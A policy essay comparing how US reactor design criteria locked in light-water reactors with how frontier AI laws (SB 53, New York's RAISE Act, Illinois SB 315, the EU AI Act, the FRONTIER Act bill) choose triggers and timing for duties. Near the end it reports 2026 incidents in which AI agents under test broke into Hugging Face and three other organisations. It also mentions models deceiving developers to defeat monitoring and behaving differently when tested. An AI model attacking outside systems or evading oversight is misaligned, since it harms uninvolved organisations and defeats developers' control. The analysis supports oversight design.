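An applicant whose reactor used another coolant had to write its own criteria and explain how they met the purpose of the originals. It also had to determine which of the other licensing rules applied and seek exemptions from those that applied but made no sense for its design. NRC staff have described deciding the technical requirements for advanced reactors "on a case-by-case basis". This approach is flexible, but it leaves developers unsure what the agency will require until they have spent a good deal on the design.

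The NRC knew of the problem by April 1993, when its staff sent the commissioners a paper on how several advanced designs, including one cooled by helium and one by sodium, related to existing requirements. The industry had "consistently" raised the need to clarify the criteria, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Advanced (Non-Light Water) Reactors* (2014). The original text of Appendix A had described the criteria as incomplete and said that regulators expected to add to them and change them from time to time.

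### The Long Mott application

The Long Mott plant in Texas will have four Xe-100 reactors, a helium-cooled design by X-energy, and will mainly supply steam to a Dow chemical site. Its construction permit is the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in the United States in nearly 60 years, as World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reported on 10 November.

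The NRC reviewed the application on an 18-month schedule, which puts the start at around May 2025. Kovaleski reports in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* that the agency finished its environmental assessment in May 2026, with a finding of no significant impact, completed its safety evaluation in October, a month early, and issued the permit in November. The permit allows construction only, so the company needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel.

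The NRC took 14 months to review the Tennessee Valley Authority's application for a small light-water reactor, of the boiling-water type, at Clinch River, which was four months less than it took to review Long Mott (NRC, 2026). The comparison is rough because the projects differed in more than their coolant. Long Mott was also the agency's first approval of an advanced plant with several reactor modules, of a pebble-bed core, and of a design that refuels while running.

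The NRC bills applicants by the hour for its staff's time, so a longer review costs more. What the two applicants spent, including on their own engineers and lawyers, would measure the burden better than the length of the review. Much of the extra expense of an unfamiliar design probably comes before the developer applies, while it is still negotiating the criteria for the design.

### How long the repair took

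The NRC revised the rules in two stages. In July 2013 it began a joint project with the Department of Energy to adapt the general design criteria. The department reviewed six reactor technologies and proposed one set of criteria for all six, plus separate sets for sodium-cooled and high-temperature gas-cooled reactors. The NRC issued its own version, *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors*, in April 2018. Applicants could start from these non-binding criteria, but each remained responsible for developing criteria that suited its plant.

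Congress ordered the second stage in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, which required the NRC to write a licensing rule for any reactor technology by the end of 2027. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 then lowered the hourly fees for advanced-reactor applicants and required the agency to make efficiency part of its mission. The rule required by the 2019 act, 10 CFR Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. In its summary of the rule, the NRC acknowledged that it had developed the existing requirements primarily for light-water reactors.

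Part 53 relies more on analysis of a plant's risks and less on prescribed equipment. It is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older routes, Part 50 and the 1989 alternative in Part 52, remain open. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still contained the 1971 wording about water-cooled plants in late August 2026. Adding new rules alongside old ones in this way is an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call layering.

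The length of the delay depends on where the count starts and on what counts as a working alternative:

| Starting point | Years to the substitute criteria (April 2018) | Years to Part 53 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators adopt the criteria, February 1971 | 47 | 55 |
| NRC staff raise the fit of advanced designs, April 1993 | 25 | 33 |
| Sorensen reviews each criterion, January 2002 | 16 | 24 |
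| Congress orders a new rule, January 2019 | — | 7 |

The 1993 paper is a reasonable starting point because the agency's own staff had by then raised the matter with the people who could change the rules. Developers may well have complained earlier. Usable substitute criteria followed 25 years after the paper, and a binding rule for all technologies after 33.

Two commercial plants without water cooling now hold US construction permits. TerraPower's sodium-cooled Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming received its permit in March 2026 (The Western Journal, *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer*), and Long Mott followed in November. The NRC had already permitted some smaller test reactors, including Kairos Power's molten-salt-cooled Hermes in 2023.

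The NRC did not issue either commercial permit under its new rule, Part 53. Applicants could not file under Part 53 before it took effect, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. By then, Kemmerer had its permit and the Long Mott review was about a year old, so both projects must have used the older rules, with the help of newer guidance.

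### Whether regulation was the main obstacle

These two permits support the view that the old rules were never an absolute barrier, as do two earlier cases. Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled plant in Colorado, received its construction permit in 1968, before the criteria existed, and its operating licence in 1973, after they were adopted. It ran, not very reliably, until 1989. Licensing of the sodium-cooled Clinch River breeder was well advanced when Congress stopped funding the project in 1983; NRC staff had published a safety evaluation that March.

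Light-water developers also had few customers for much of this period. Every US nuclear plant operating in 2018 received its construction permit between 1964 and 1978. If utilities were not ordering even the reactor that the rules suited best, better rules for other reactors would probably not have produced many orders either. Lindberg expects a crisis of confidence in light-water reactors to end nuclear construction altogether rather than help other designs, and he saw no push from governments or utilities towards those designs after past accidents.

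Money and demand also help explain the recent change. In 2020 the Department of Energy chose TerraPower and X-energy for a programme that shares the cost of demonstration plants, so the two commercial permits went to designs with large public subsidies. Long Mott also has a customer that wants high-temperature steam. Lindberg had suggested industrial heat as a niche where a new reactor could be proven without first competing in the main electricity market.

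Light-water reactors may have been good enough. They worked, operators improved them, and their disadvantages in fuel use and waste were tolerable while uranium was plentiful. Even if licensing rules favored no design, a utility would need to expect a large gain to justify building an unfamiliar reactor.

Still, the record of successful applications understates the effect of regulation, because it leaves out any developer that gave up before applying. The NRC said it expected its 2018 guide to reduce regulatory uncertainty and speed up licensing, which suggests that the earlier arrangements had slowed applicants down. The rules probably added delay and risk to projects that already had weak prospects, but there is not enough evidence to say how many would have gone ahead otherwise.

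### Lock-in in the technology and in the rules

As a technology, light water meets three of the four tests for lock-in fairly well. Each plant made the next one cheaper and easier to sell. A utility that switched would have given up that advantage and taken on the risk of building a first-of-a-kind plant. The order of events mattered too, since Canada, Britain and France began with other reactors, while the US Navy's choice put light water ahead in the largest market. It is doubtful whether light water meets the fourth test, that a better rival was available, for the same reasons that Cowan's claim of inferiority is hard to establish.

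The design criteria are a weaker case. A better alternative was available, at least in outline, by 2002, when Sorensen suggested that regulators could rewrite the criteria in terms of risk and make them technology-neutral. The old criteria also became more attractive with use, since each light-water review gave staff and applicants more precedents to draw on. But it is hard to find anyone with power over the rules who stood to lose much from changing them. Owners of light-water plants could carry on as before once the new route was optional, and the agency's main burden was writing it.

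That looks more like excess inertia. Developers were reluctant to apply without suitable rules, and the NRC had little reason to write rules while few developers were applying. An order from Congress and public money for demonstration plants gave both sides a reason to act. The criteria favoured light-water reactors because those reactors already dominated, so their content reflects that earlier historical accident rather than a second one.

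### Comparing reactor rules with AI rules

Rule-writers in both fields started from existing systems. The general design criteria reflect reactor engineering of the mid-1960s, and the first AI statutes reflect company frameworks from 2023 and 2024. Sorensen's warning about misplaced attention applies to AI too. A developer could run every test that a law requires at release while its most serious risks came from something the law's drafters had not considered.

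The reactor case also suggests that calling a rule provisional may not keep it open to change. Regulators in 1971 expected to revise the criteria, much as Anthropic expected in 2023 to revise its framework. Anthropic has since revised its framework repeatedly, because it could act alone. The NRC had to consult the public, satisfy its commissioners and defend a new rule as safe, and a general replacement took an act of Congress. An AI framework could become similarly slow to change if a statute fixed its contents, which SB 53 mostly does not do.

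AI has no real counterpart to the physical obstacles to replacing a reactor design. US utilities in 1990 wanted new light-water reactors to last 60 years, according to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), and nobody can switch a reactor to a different coolant after it is built. An AI company can rewrite a safety document in weeks and run a different set of tests on its next model. Anything that makes AI rules hard to replace will have to come from laws, contracts, professional skills and political bargains, which are usually easier to change than a power station.

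The legal obstacle also differs. Nobody may build a commercial reactor in the United States without a permit, so rules that fit a design poorly can stop a project. SB 53 requires no such approval. A California developer that invents a better way to assess its models can use it immediately, provided that it still publishes the framework and thresholds the law requires. It may have to keep paying for the old method as well.

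In other respects AI rules may be harder to repair. Reactor developers knew that the criteria were costing them money, so they had reason to complain until Congress acted. If an AI rule omits a serious risk, the companies it covers may save money, and the people exposed to the risk may not know about it. Pressure for reform would then have to come from researchers, officials or an accident.

AI also changes much faster than reactors do. The light-water plants of the 1990s still resembled those the criteria were written for, so the criteria kept working for most of the industry while the argument over other designs continued. Seven years passed between the 2019 statute and Part 53, more than twice as long as frontier safety frameworks have existed.

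## Models or companies as the unit of regulation

US regulators wrote their nuclear reactor criteria around one kind of reactor, and the first frontier AI laws are similarly built around the individual model. Critics would regulate companies instead. The debate often conflates two questions. The first is what the coverage trigger should be, meaning the test that decides whom a law binds. The second is whether the resulting duties should apply to a particular model or to the company's conduct as a whole.

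A law can use models to decide which companies it covers and still impose requirements on the whole company, or the reverse. It could cover any company that has trained one very large model and require that company to vet all its staff, including those who never touch the model. It could also cover any company that spends heavily on AI and require only that it test each new model. Someone who objects to using models to decide which companies are covered may therefore have no objection to requiring tests of those models.

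### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Most triggers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's vetoed SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. No research had found that models become dangerous at that point, and most supporters defended the number as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper in July 2025, twelve weeks before SB 53 became law. The paper's main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it to reason through a question before answering. It outperformed other leading models in mathematics and coding, and did better when given more time to reason. Some of its ability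 therefore came from inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers.

OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's line. They cite figures from Microsoft researchers, which they warn may be mistaken, of about 100 billion parameters for o1-mini and 300 billion for o1-preview. A common rule of thumb puts basic training at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, says leading models seem to use around 15 trillion tokens. Together these give a rough estimate:

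- o1-mini: 6 × 10^11 parameters × 1.5 × 10^13 tokens = 9 × 10^24 operations
- o1-preview: 6 × (3 × 10^11) parameters × 1.5 × 10^13 tokens = 2.7 × 10^25 operations

On these figures, o1-mini's training compute was about 9 percent of the 10^26 threshold. It would have stayed far below the threshold even if later training had doubled the total.

The newer statutes address part of this criticism. Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" to mean only the compute used before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and feedback. SB 53 also counts compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so a developer that moves work into those stages does not automatically fall below California's threshold. But the statute does not count inference compute or add up the compute behind dozens of small models that work together as one system.

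Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a training run crashes at 4 × 10^25 operations, restarts from a copy saved at 3 × 10^25 and finishes at 9.5 × 10^25. The finished model reflects 9.5 × 10^25 operations, but the developer performed 1.05 × 10^26, so whether the model crosses a threshold of 10^26 depends on whether the lost work counts. Similar questions arise about compute used to generate artificial training data, about failed experiments, and about any future model that keeps learning while customers use it.

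Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but worry that states will answer them differently, so that the same model is covered in one state but not in another. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit training runs without making anyone safer.

A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier will cross 10^26 operations, and small companies will come under rules meant for the leading developers. Replacing the threshold with a direct test for dangerous abilities would let a developer stay outside the law by not testing for those abilities.

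### If scale stops being the main route

Caputo extends the criticism from one threshold to the laws as a group. When progress came mainly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, regulators could roughly predict which companies would build the most capable models by watching which ones were amassing chips. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations and the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order both relied on this link between chips and capability.

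He wrote in early 2025, when several leading developers were reportedly disappointed by their latest large training runs. His paper considers what would happen if pretraining reached a ceiling, which he calls the pretraining frontier. The leaders would no longer need so many chips for ever larger runs, chips would become cheaper, and more companies would reach the same level. Regulators would then have to watch more developers, who would be using less predictable methods to get further ahead.

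Caputo treats this as one of several possibilities. Spending more on inference compute, artificial training data or automated research could again produce progress, which would keep the largest companies ahead.

His argument supports a company test only if frontier development stays expensive but the money moves from pretraining to other kinds of work. Spending would then identify the leading developers better than training compute does. If frontier development becomes cheap, a high spending threshold will miss new developers just as a compute threshold will. The choice between the two tests therefore depends largely on a forecast about costs.

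### Risks from the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main argument, about duties, is that even a perfect measure of each model's abilities would miss some risks because they come from how a company behaves. For example, a developer might guard a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models, or it might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

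Models can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a company has a highly capable AI agent that lacks sensitive knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Testing each separately might reveal little risk, even though the two could do serious harm together.

Laws that attach duties to models must also define when a model is new. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. A strict definition would require reports on trivial changes, and a loose one could leave important changes unreported. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that, whether or not a model counts as new, covered developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and separately on decisions likely to add substantial risk.

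They compare AI companies with banks rather than drug makers. Changes in a drug maker's procedures rarely make the drugs it has already shipped riskier, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. An AI service that the developer runs and keeps updating is more like the bank's product. The comparison works less well for models whose weights anyone can download. As Ball acknowledges, their developers often cannot monitor use, and users can remove the safeguards.

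Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say lawmakers could count only spending on compute instead. They expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates, since the set of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do.

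They also discuss a hybrid in which training one model with 10^26 operations would subject a developer to company-wide duties. The hybrid would keep some weaknesses of a compute trigger, but they consider it a possible intermediate step.

### The advantages of a model test

Compute has practical advantages. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that regulators can measure and verify it, and that developers can estimate it before training starts, so a company can find out early whether the law will apply. Measuring spending requires judgments of its own, such as how much of a shared data centre's cost belongs to AI development. A test based on planned spending also depends on what the company says it intends to spend.

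Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can easily drift from its purpose.

For some dangers, the model is also the right unit to regulate. Someone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without the company's staff or procedures, and a model that gives useful advice on making a weapon will do so no matter who owns it. Tying a duty to the model gives the developer a specific system to test and, if necessary, withhold.

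Rules that apply to models can also cover a small company that builds something dangerous. California's legislature exempted smaller developers from most of SB 53, but it acknowledged in its findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, rules for the largest developers may not be enough, though they think those rules will still be necessary. They say they have no very good answer for the rest.

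### Ways round a company test

The obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to divide the company. A developer that spends $1.8 billion could spend $900 million through each of two subsidiaries, leaving both below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to handle this, for example by treating companies under common control as one. With so few developers at the frontier, an attempt would also be hard to hide.

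California, New York and Illinois define an affiliate as a person that directly or indirectly controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another person. California and New York add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so a large company cannot get under the revenue threshold by moving its training into a small subsidiary.

A spin-off that the parent no longer controls is harder to catch. Suppose a large company gives an independent laboratory money and chips in return for a minority stake and a licence to use the laboratory's models. The laboratory, which has little revenue, does all the training. The large company has high revenue but only licenses the models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not treat companies that only license or host other developers'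 models as frontier developers. Unless the stake amounts to control, neither company owes the duties reserved for large developers. Companies make such deals for ordinary commercial reasons, so the arrangement need not look like evasion.

New York has two provisions that may help. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which SB 53's definitions do not mention. New York also requires privately held large developers to tell the state who owns 5 percent or more of them.

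The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other "through an intermediary", while the state laws cover control exercised "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal bill would count a grandparent company's revenue but not that of a parent that owns the developer directly. This omission may be accidental. A court might reject that reading, and the sponsors could fix the bill by changing a few words.

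Companies can also avoid a compute threshold by splitting training between them. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops on how to define frontier AI, compared such thresholds with US bank reporting rules, which have led people to break up large transactions to stay below $10,000. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. One company could train a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and sell it to another, which trains it with 5 × 10^25 more. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company would have used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

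### The triggers in five instruments

The three state laws, the EU AI Act and the federal bill all begin with a test of the model, and four of the five add a test of the company.

| Instrument | Test of the model | Test of the company |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | For most duties: revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, with affiliates |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California |
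| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the same as California | Presumably the same as California |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations; or designation by the European Commission | None |
| FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both over 36 months, with affiliates |

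Illinois modelled its act in significant part on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This is probably why it uses California's numbers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the European law, a model that exceeds the compute threshold is presumed to be covered, but a model below the threshold can also qualify. Bullock and colleagues list the other factors the Commission can weigh, including the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. The EU can use these factors to cover a model like o1-mini. Caputo doubts that regulators will use them widely, because they lack the staff to assess every general-purpose model and will tend to rely on the compute threshold.

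According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but it reveals little about what the company has built.

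### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies illustrate these differences: a giant, a start-up and a small-model company. The money figures are totals for the past three years, and all three companies operate in every jurisdiction. The giant and the start-up have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. The small-model company has kept every model below that threshold and combines many of them to get its results.

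| | Giant | Start-up | Small-model company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $150 billion | $100 million | $8 billion |
| AI spending | $60 billion | $1.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Model above 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Full duties | Basic duties | None |
| SB 315, if it uses the same numbers | Full duties, with audits | Basic duties, no audits | None |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Only if a model exceeds 10^25 or otherwise qualifies |
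| FRONTIER Act bill | Very large tier | Large tier | None |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test | Covered | Depends on timing | Covered |

A very large AI company falls under all of these laws. In California and New York, a start-up that develops frontier models does not need a safety framework, but it must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, report serious safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

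New York's original test would probably have covered the start-up, which needed to spend only 7 percent of its $1.5 billion on computing for frontier models to pass the $100 million threshold. The federal bill would also cover it, and would require a framework and an annual compliance audit. But the bill's large tier requires revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would stay in the lowest tier if it had sold nothing.

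The start-up might also fall outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which would cover it only if it spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year or planned to do so in the current one. If it spread its spending evenly, it would spend $500 million a year, half that threshold. A company test set high enough to exempt small businesses can thus also exempt a developer that a model test would cover.

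The small-model company is the hardest case for the American laws. It exceeds both of the federal bill's money thresholds for a very large developer, but the bill places no duties on it because it has never trained a frontier model. None of the three state laws covers it either. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would easily cover it, at an average of $4 billion a year. The EU could also cover it, but only through the company's models.

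Such a company may not exist. Bullock and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a model with more than 10^26 operations would cost over $100 million, which is a small part of a $12 billion budget. A company with that much money would probably have trained at least one model above the threshold, unless it had found a better use for the compute or wanted to avoid being covered by the law. The gap would matter more if the methods behind o1-mini made very large training runs less useful.

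### Why the model still comes first

These mixed triggers still depend on the model test, although they look like a move towards regulating companies. In the three state laws and the federal bill, the money thresholds only distinguish among developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. They can remove or add duties for those developers, but they cannot extend the rules to a company that has no frontier model.

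The California and New York laws apply only when both tests are met. Bullock and colleagues' history of SB 1047 shows how much this matters. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations or were likely to perform as well as models that had. The final version required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. The Senate version could therefore cover capable models trained with little compute, while the final version excluded models that were cheap to train. The later laws in California and New York share the concern about covering cheap models.

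The duties have moved further towards the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance, and the federal bill would have an outside body assess the governance of the very largest developers. These obligations cover more than a single model's test results, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid would have a similar structure. Yet most of the duties still refer to frontier models. For example, SB 53 requires the framework to cover security for unreleased model weights but does not mention the secret training methods that Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about.

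A covered company's smaller models can also fall outside the framework, however capable they are. New York's original law expressly included some distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. The law covered those that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The amended definition of a frontier model refers only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

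The model-centred design is somewhat harder to leave than the triggers alone suggest, because the law's duties also depend on frontier models. If California extended SB 53 to the small-model company by adding "or any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI", the company would have almost nothing to do, because the statute requires a framework for a developer's frontier models and this company has none. The legislature would also have to rewrite the duties and the definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to incidents involving a frontier model. It could do so, but it would be reopening most of the law's substance.

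## Release as the moment when duties apply

The first AI laws use release as their main checkpoint, which, like their unit of regulation, comes from the companies' frameworks. A large developer must publish a summary of a model's catastrophic risks by the day outsiders start using the model. By then, the developer's own staff may have used it for months. The laws do cover that earlier period, but mostly through commitments the developer writes for itself and reports the public never sees.

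### Why the early frameworks tested at release

Much of the early concern was about misuse. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon cannot get it until the developer gives them access, so a test just before release comes at the last moment when the developer can still refuse. Testing then is also convenient, because a finished model is easier to test than a half-trained one and the company already has to decide whether to release it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks also placed some limits on training, but a bad test result mainly affected what the company could release.

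Applying duties at release makes sense if harm begins with outside users, as it largely does when models help people with weapons. But harm can also begin before release. A thief might copy a model's weights from the developer's servers, or the company might run the model as an agent with access to its own code and networks, and the agent might do something its operators did not intend.

Testing at release also assumes that the model won't change afterward. But developers keep updating their models, and users can get more out of the same weights by adding tools or letting the model run longer. The laws therefore require a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model. SB 53 lets each developer explain in its own framework what counts as substantial. The federal bill would have the Commerce Department write the criteria, and gives examples such as releasing the weights or adding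 a feature.

A low score on a capability test may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers did not find a way to bring it out. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently in one. By release, the developer has already paid for the training and probably planned a launch, so it has a strong incentive to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

### What the laws require, and when

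SB 53 requires a public report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new frontier model. In AGORA's copy of the statute, deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It does not include giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A restricted release to a few customers therefore counts as deployment, but tests by an outside laboratory and a company's use of its own model do not.

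The word "concurrently" allows a developer to publish its report at the same moment as it releases the model, which leaves nobody outside the company time to object. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording, as do the federal bill and, according to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The amended law contains no such ban, so it requires disclosure at release but sets no legal test of whether the model is safe enough.

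Internal use gets different treatment. In California, a large developer's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. Neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The federal bill omits the word and refers to how the developer decides "whether to internally utilize such model", which appears to cover even limited use.

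California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. New York and the federal bill would let a developer use a different schedule only if the regulator agreed.

These summaries became confidential through a late change to California's SB 53. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a subsection on publishing internal-use assessments in the bill's August 2025 version. By 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed the removal of this duty to publish among several amendments made to address opponents' concerns.

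Other duties apply all the time, including incident reporting and the ban on misleading statements. Large developers must also follow their published framework and review it at least once a year. New York forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and the federal bill has a similar rule. The statement only gives details such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is not a licence to train.

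The European rules start earlier and are more gradual. Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the test for systemic risk, or once the developer knows it will. Under the code of practice, signatories should then run lighter evaluations throughout the model's life. They must finish a full risk assessment and report it to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

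### One model's calendar

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue starts training its first frontier model on 1 October 2027. Training ends in January 2028, staff begin using the model in March, and customers get it in September. The company has spent $5 billion on AI over three years, has staff working on the model in New York and Illinois, and plans to sell it in Europe.

The last of the state duties, including the Illinois audits, take effect on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For comparison, suppose Congress had passed the July 2026 version of the federal bill early enough for its duties to apply.

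| | October: training starts | January: training ends | March: internal use starts | September: release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; incident reporting | Nothing new | Framework covers extensive use; confidential summaries every three months | Public report |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework; incident reporting; disclosure statement | Nothing new | Same as California | Public report |
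| Illinois SB 315 | Framework; incident reporting | Audit requirement takes effect on 1 January, whatever the stage of training | Framework covers extensive use | Public report |
| EU AI Act and code | Notice to the Commission; framework | Lighter evaluations continue | Lighter evaluations continue | Full assessment and report to the AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Incident reporting; framework and disclosure statement within 90 days | Nothing new | Framework covers any use; confidential summaries every three months | Public report |

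The state laws treat a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model, so they all require something in October, mostly a description of the company's methods. An American regulator might first receive an assessment of this model around June 2028, if the developer has assessed its internal use by then. The public would get a report in September, eight months after training ended and six months after staff began using the model.

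The location of the work could delay New York's duties further. The state's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If this company trained the model in Texas and used it only in California, the law would require nothing until customers in New York got access in September.

An established developer would notice even less in October, because it would already have a framework. If the same events had happened two years earlier, in 2025 and 2026, the only state law in force would have been California's, which took effect in January 2026.

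### Emergency orders

The federal bill is the only one of these American texts that would let an official stop work on a model before release. Section 8 of the House bill allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, but only if the Secretary finds that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as one that is present or impending.

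The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, that lasts no more than 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate. To extend the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

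For the invented model, a provisional order served on 10 April 2028 could stop internal use until 25 May. The developer would have until 20 April to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If the Secretary issued a final order on the last possible day, it would last until 23 August, so the two orders together could halt work for up to 135 days.

The order would also cover retrained or modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but usually could not get a court to review a provisional order before then. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the section would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Other agencies could not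 easily work around the procedure if it proved too slow or too narrow.

The bill's definitions may be too narrow for its intended scope. A frontier model must have passed the 10^26 threshold and be available or in use in commerce. In November 2027, with the hypothetical training run only partly complete, no model would strictly meet that definition, even though the company would already be a frontier developer. A court might well read the section more broadly, since it mentions development, and the sponsors could easily correct the definition.

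The Secretary would also need to know about the danger. Before release, that information would come mainly from incident reports, the quarterly summaries and, for the very largest companies, outside assessors. The emergency power's effectiveness therefore depends on the quality of reporting on internal work.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test and about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests went back to April and that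 one of the models was internal to the company.

Both companies' models harmed outsiders while their developers were testing them, not through a customer's misuse after release. This contradicts the assumption that harm begins with outside users, and it shows that testing can itself be dangerous. Better tests at release would not have helped, because the harm happened during testing.

The state laws fit these events poorly. Giving an outside evaluator access to a model is not deployment under SB 53. A developer's own tests may not be "internal use" either, since the statute does not define the term and a company could say it was examining the model, not using it. The stronger argument for coverage is that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development, so a framework should address dangerous testing in some way, though how well it does so depends on what the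 developer wrote.

SB 53 might not even require a report afterwards. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

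A break-in that injures nobody and causes limited damage falls outside the first three categories. The fourth could apply if the agents had hidden their actions from the developer, unless the test was designed to provoke that behaviour. The Assembly committee's list of its changes to the bill includes narrowing some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The federal bill removes the injury condition, so any loss of control would be reportable within 72 hours. It does not define loss of control, but agents attacking a real company during a test would be a natural example. The European code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day deadline according to CSIS, might also cover such an attack.

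These cases show that serious incidents can happen before or apart from release, though they do not show how often. Both involved tests of hacking, so better isolation of the test systems might have prevented the damage without moving every duty earlier. Earlier testing without better isolation could make such accidents more common, because developers would spend more time testing models they understand less well.

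### Safety cases for training

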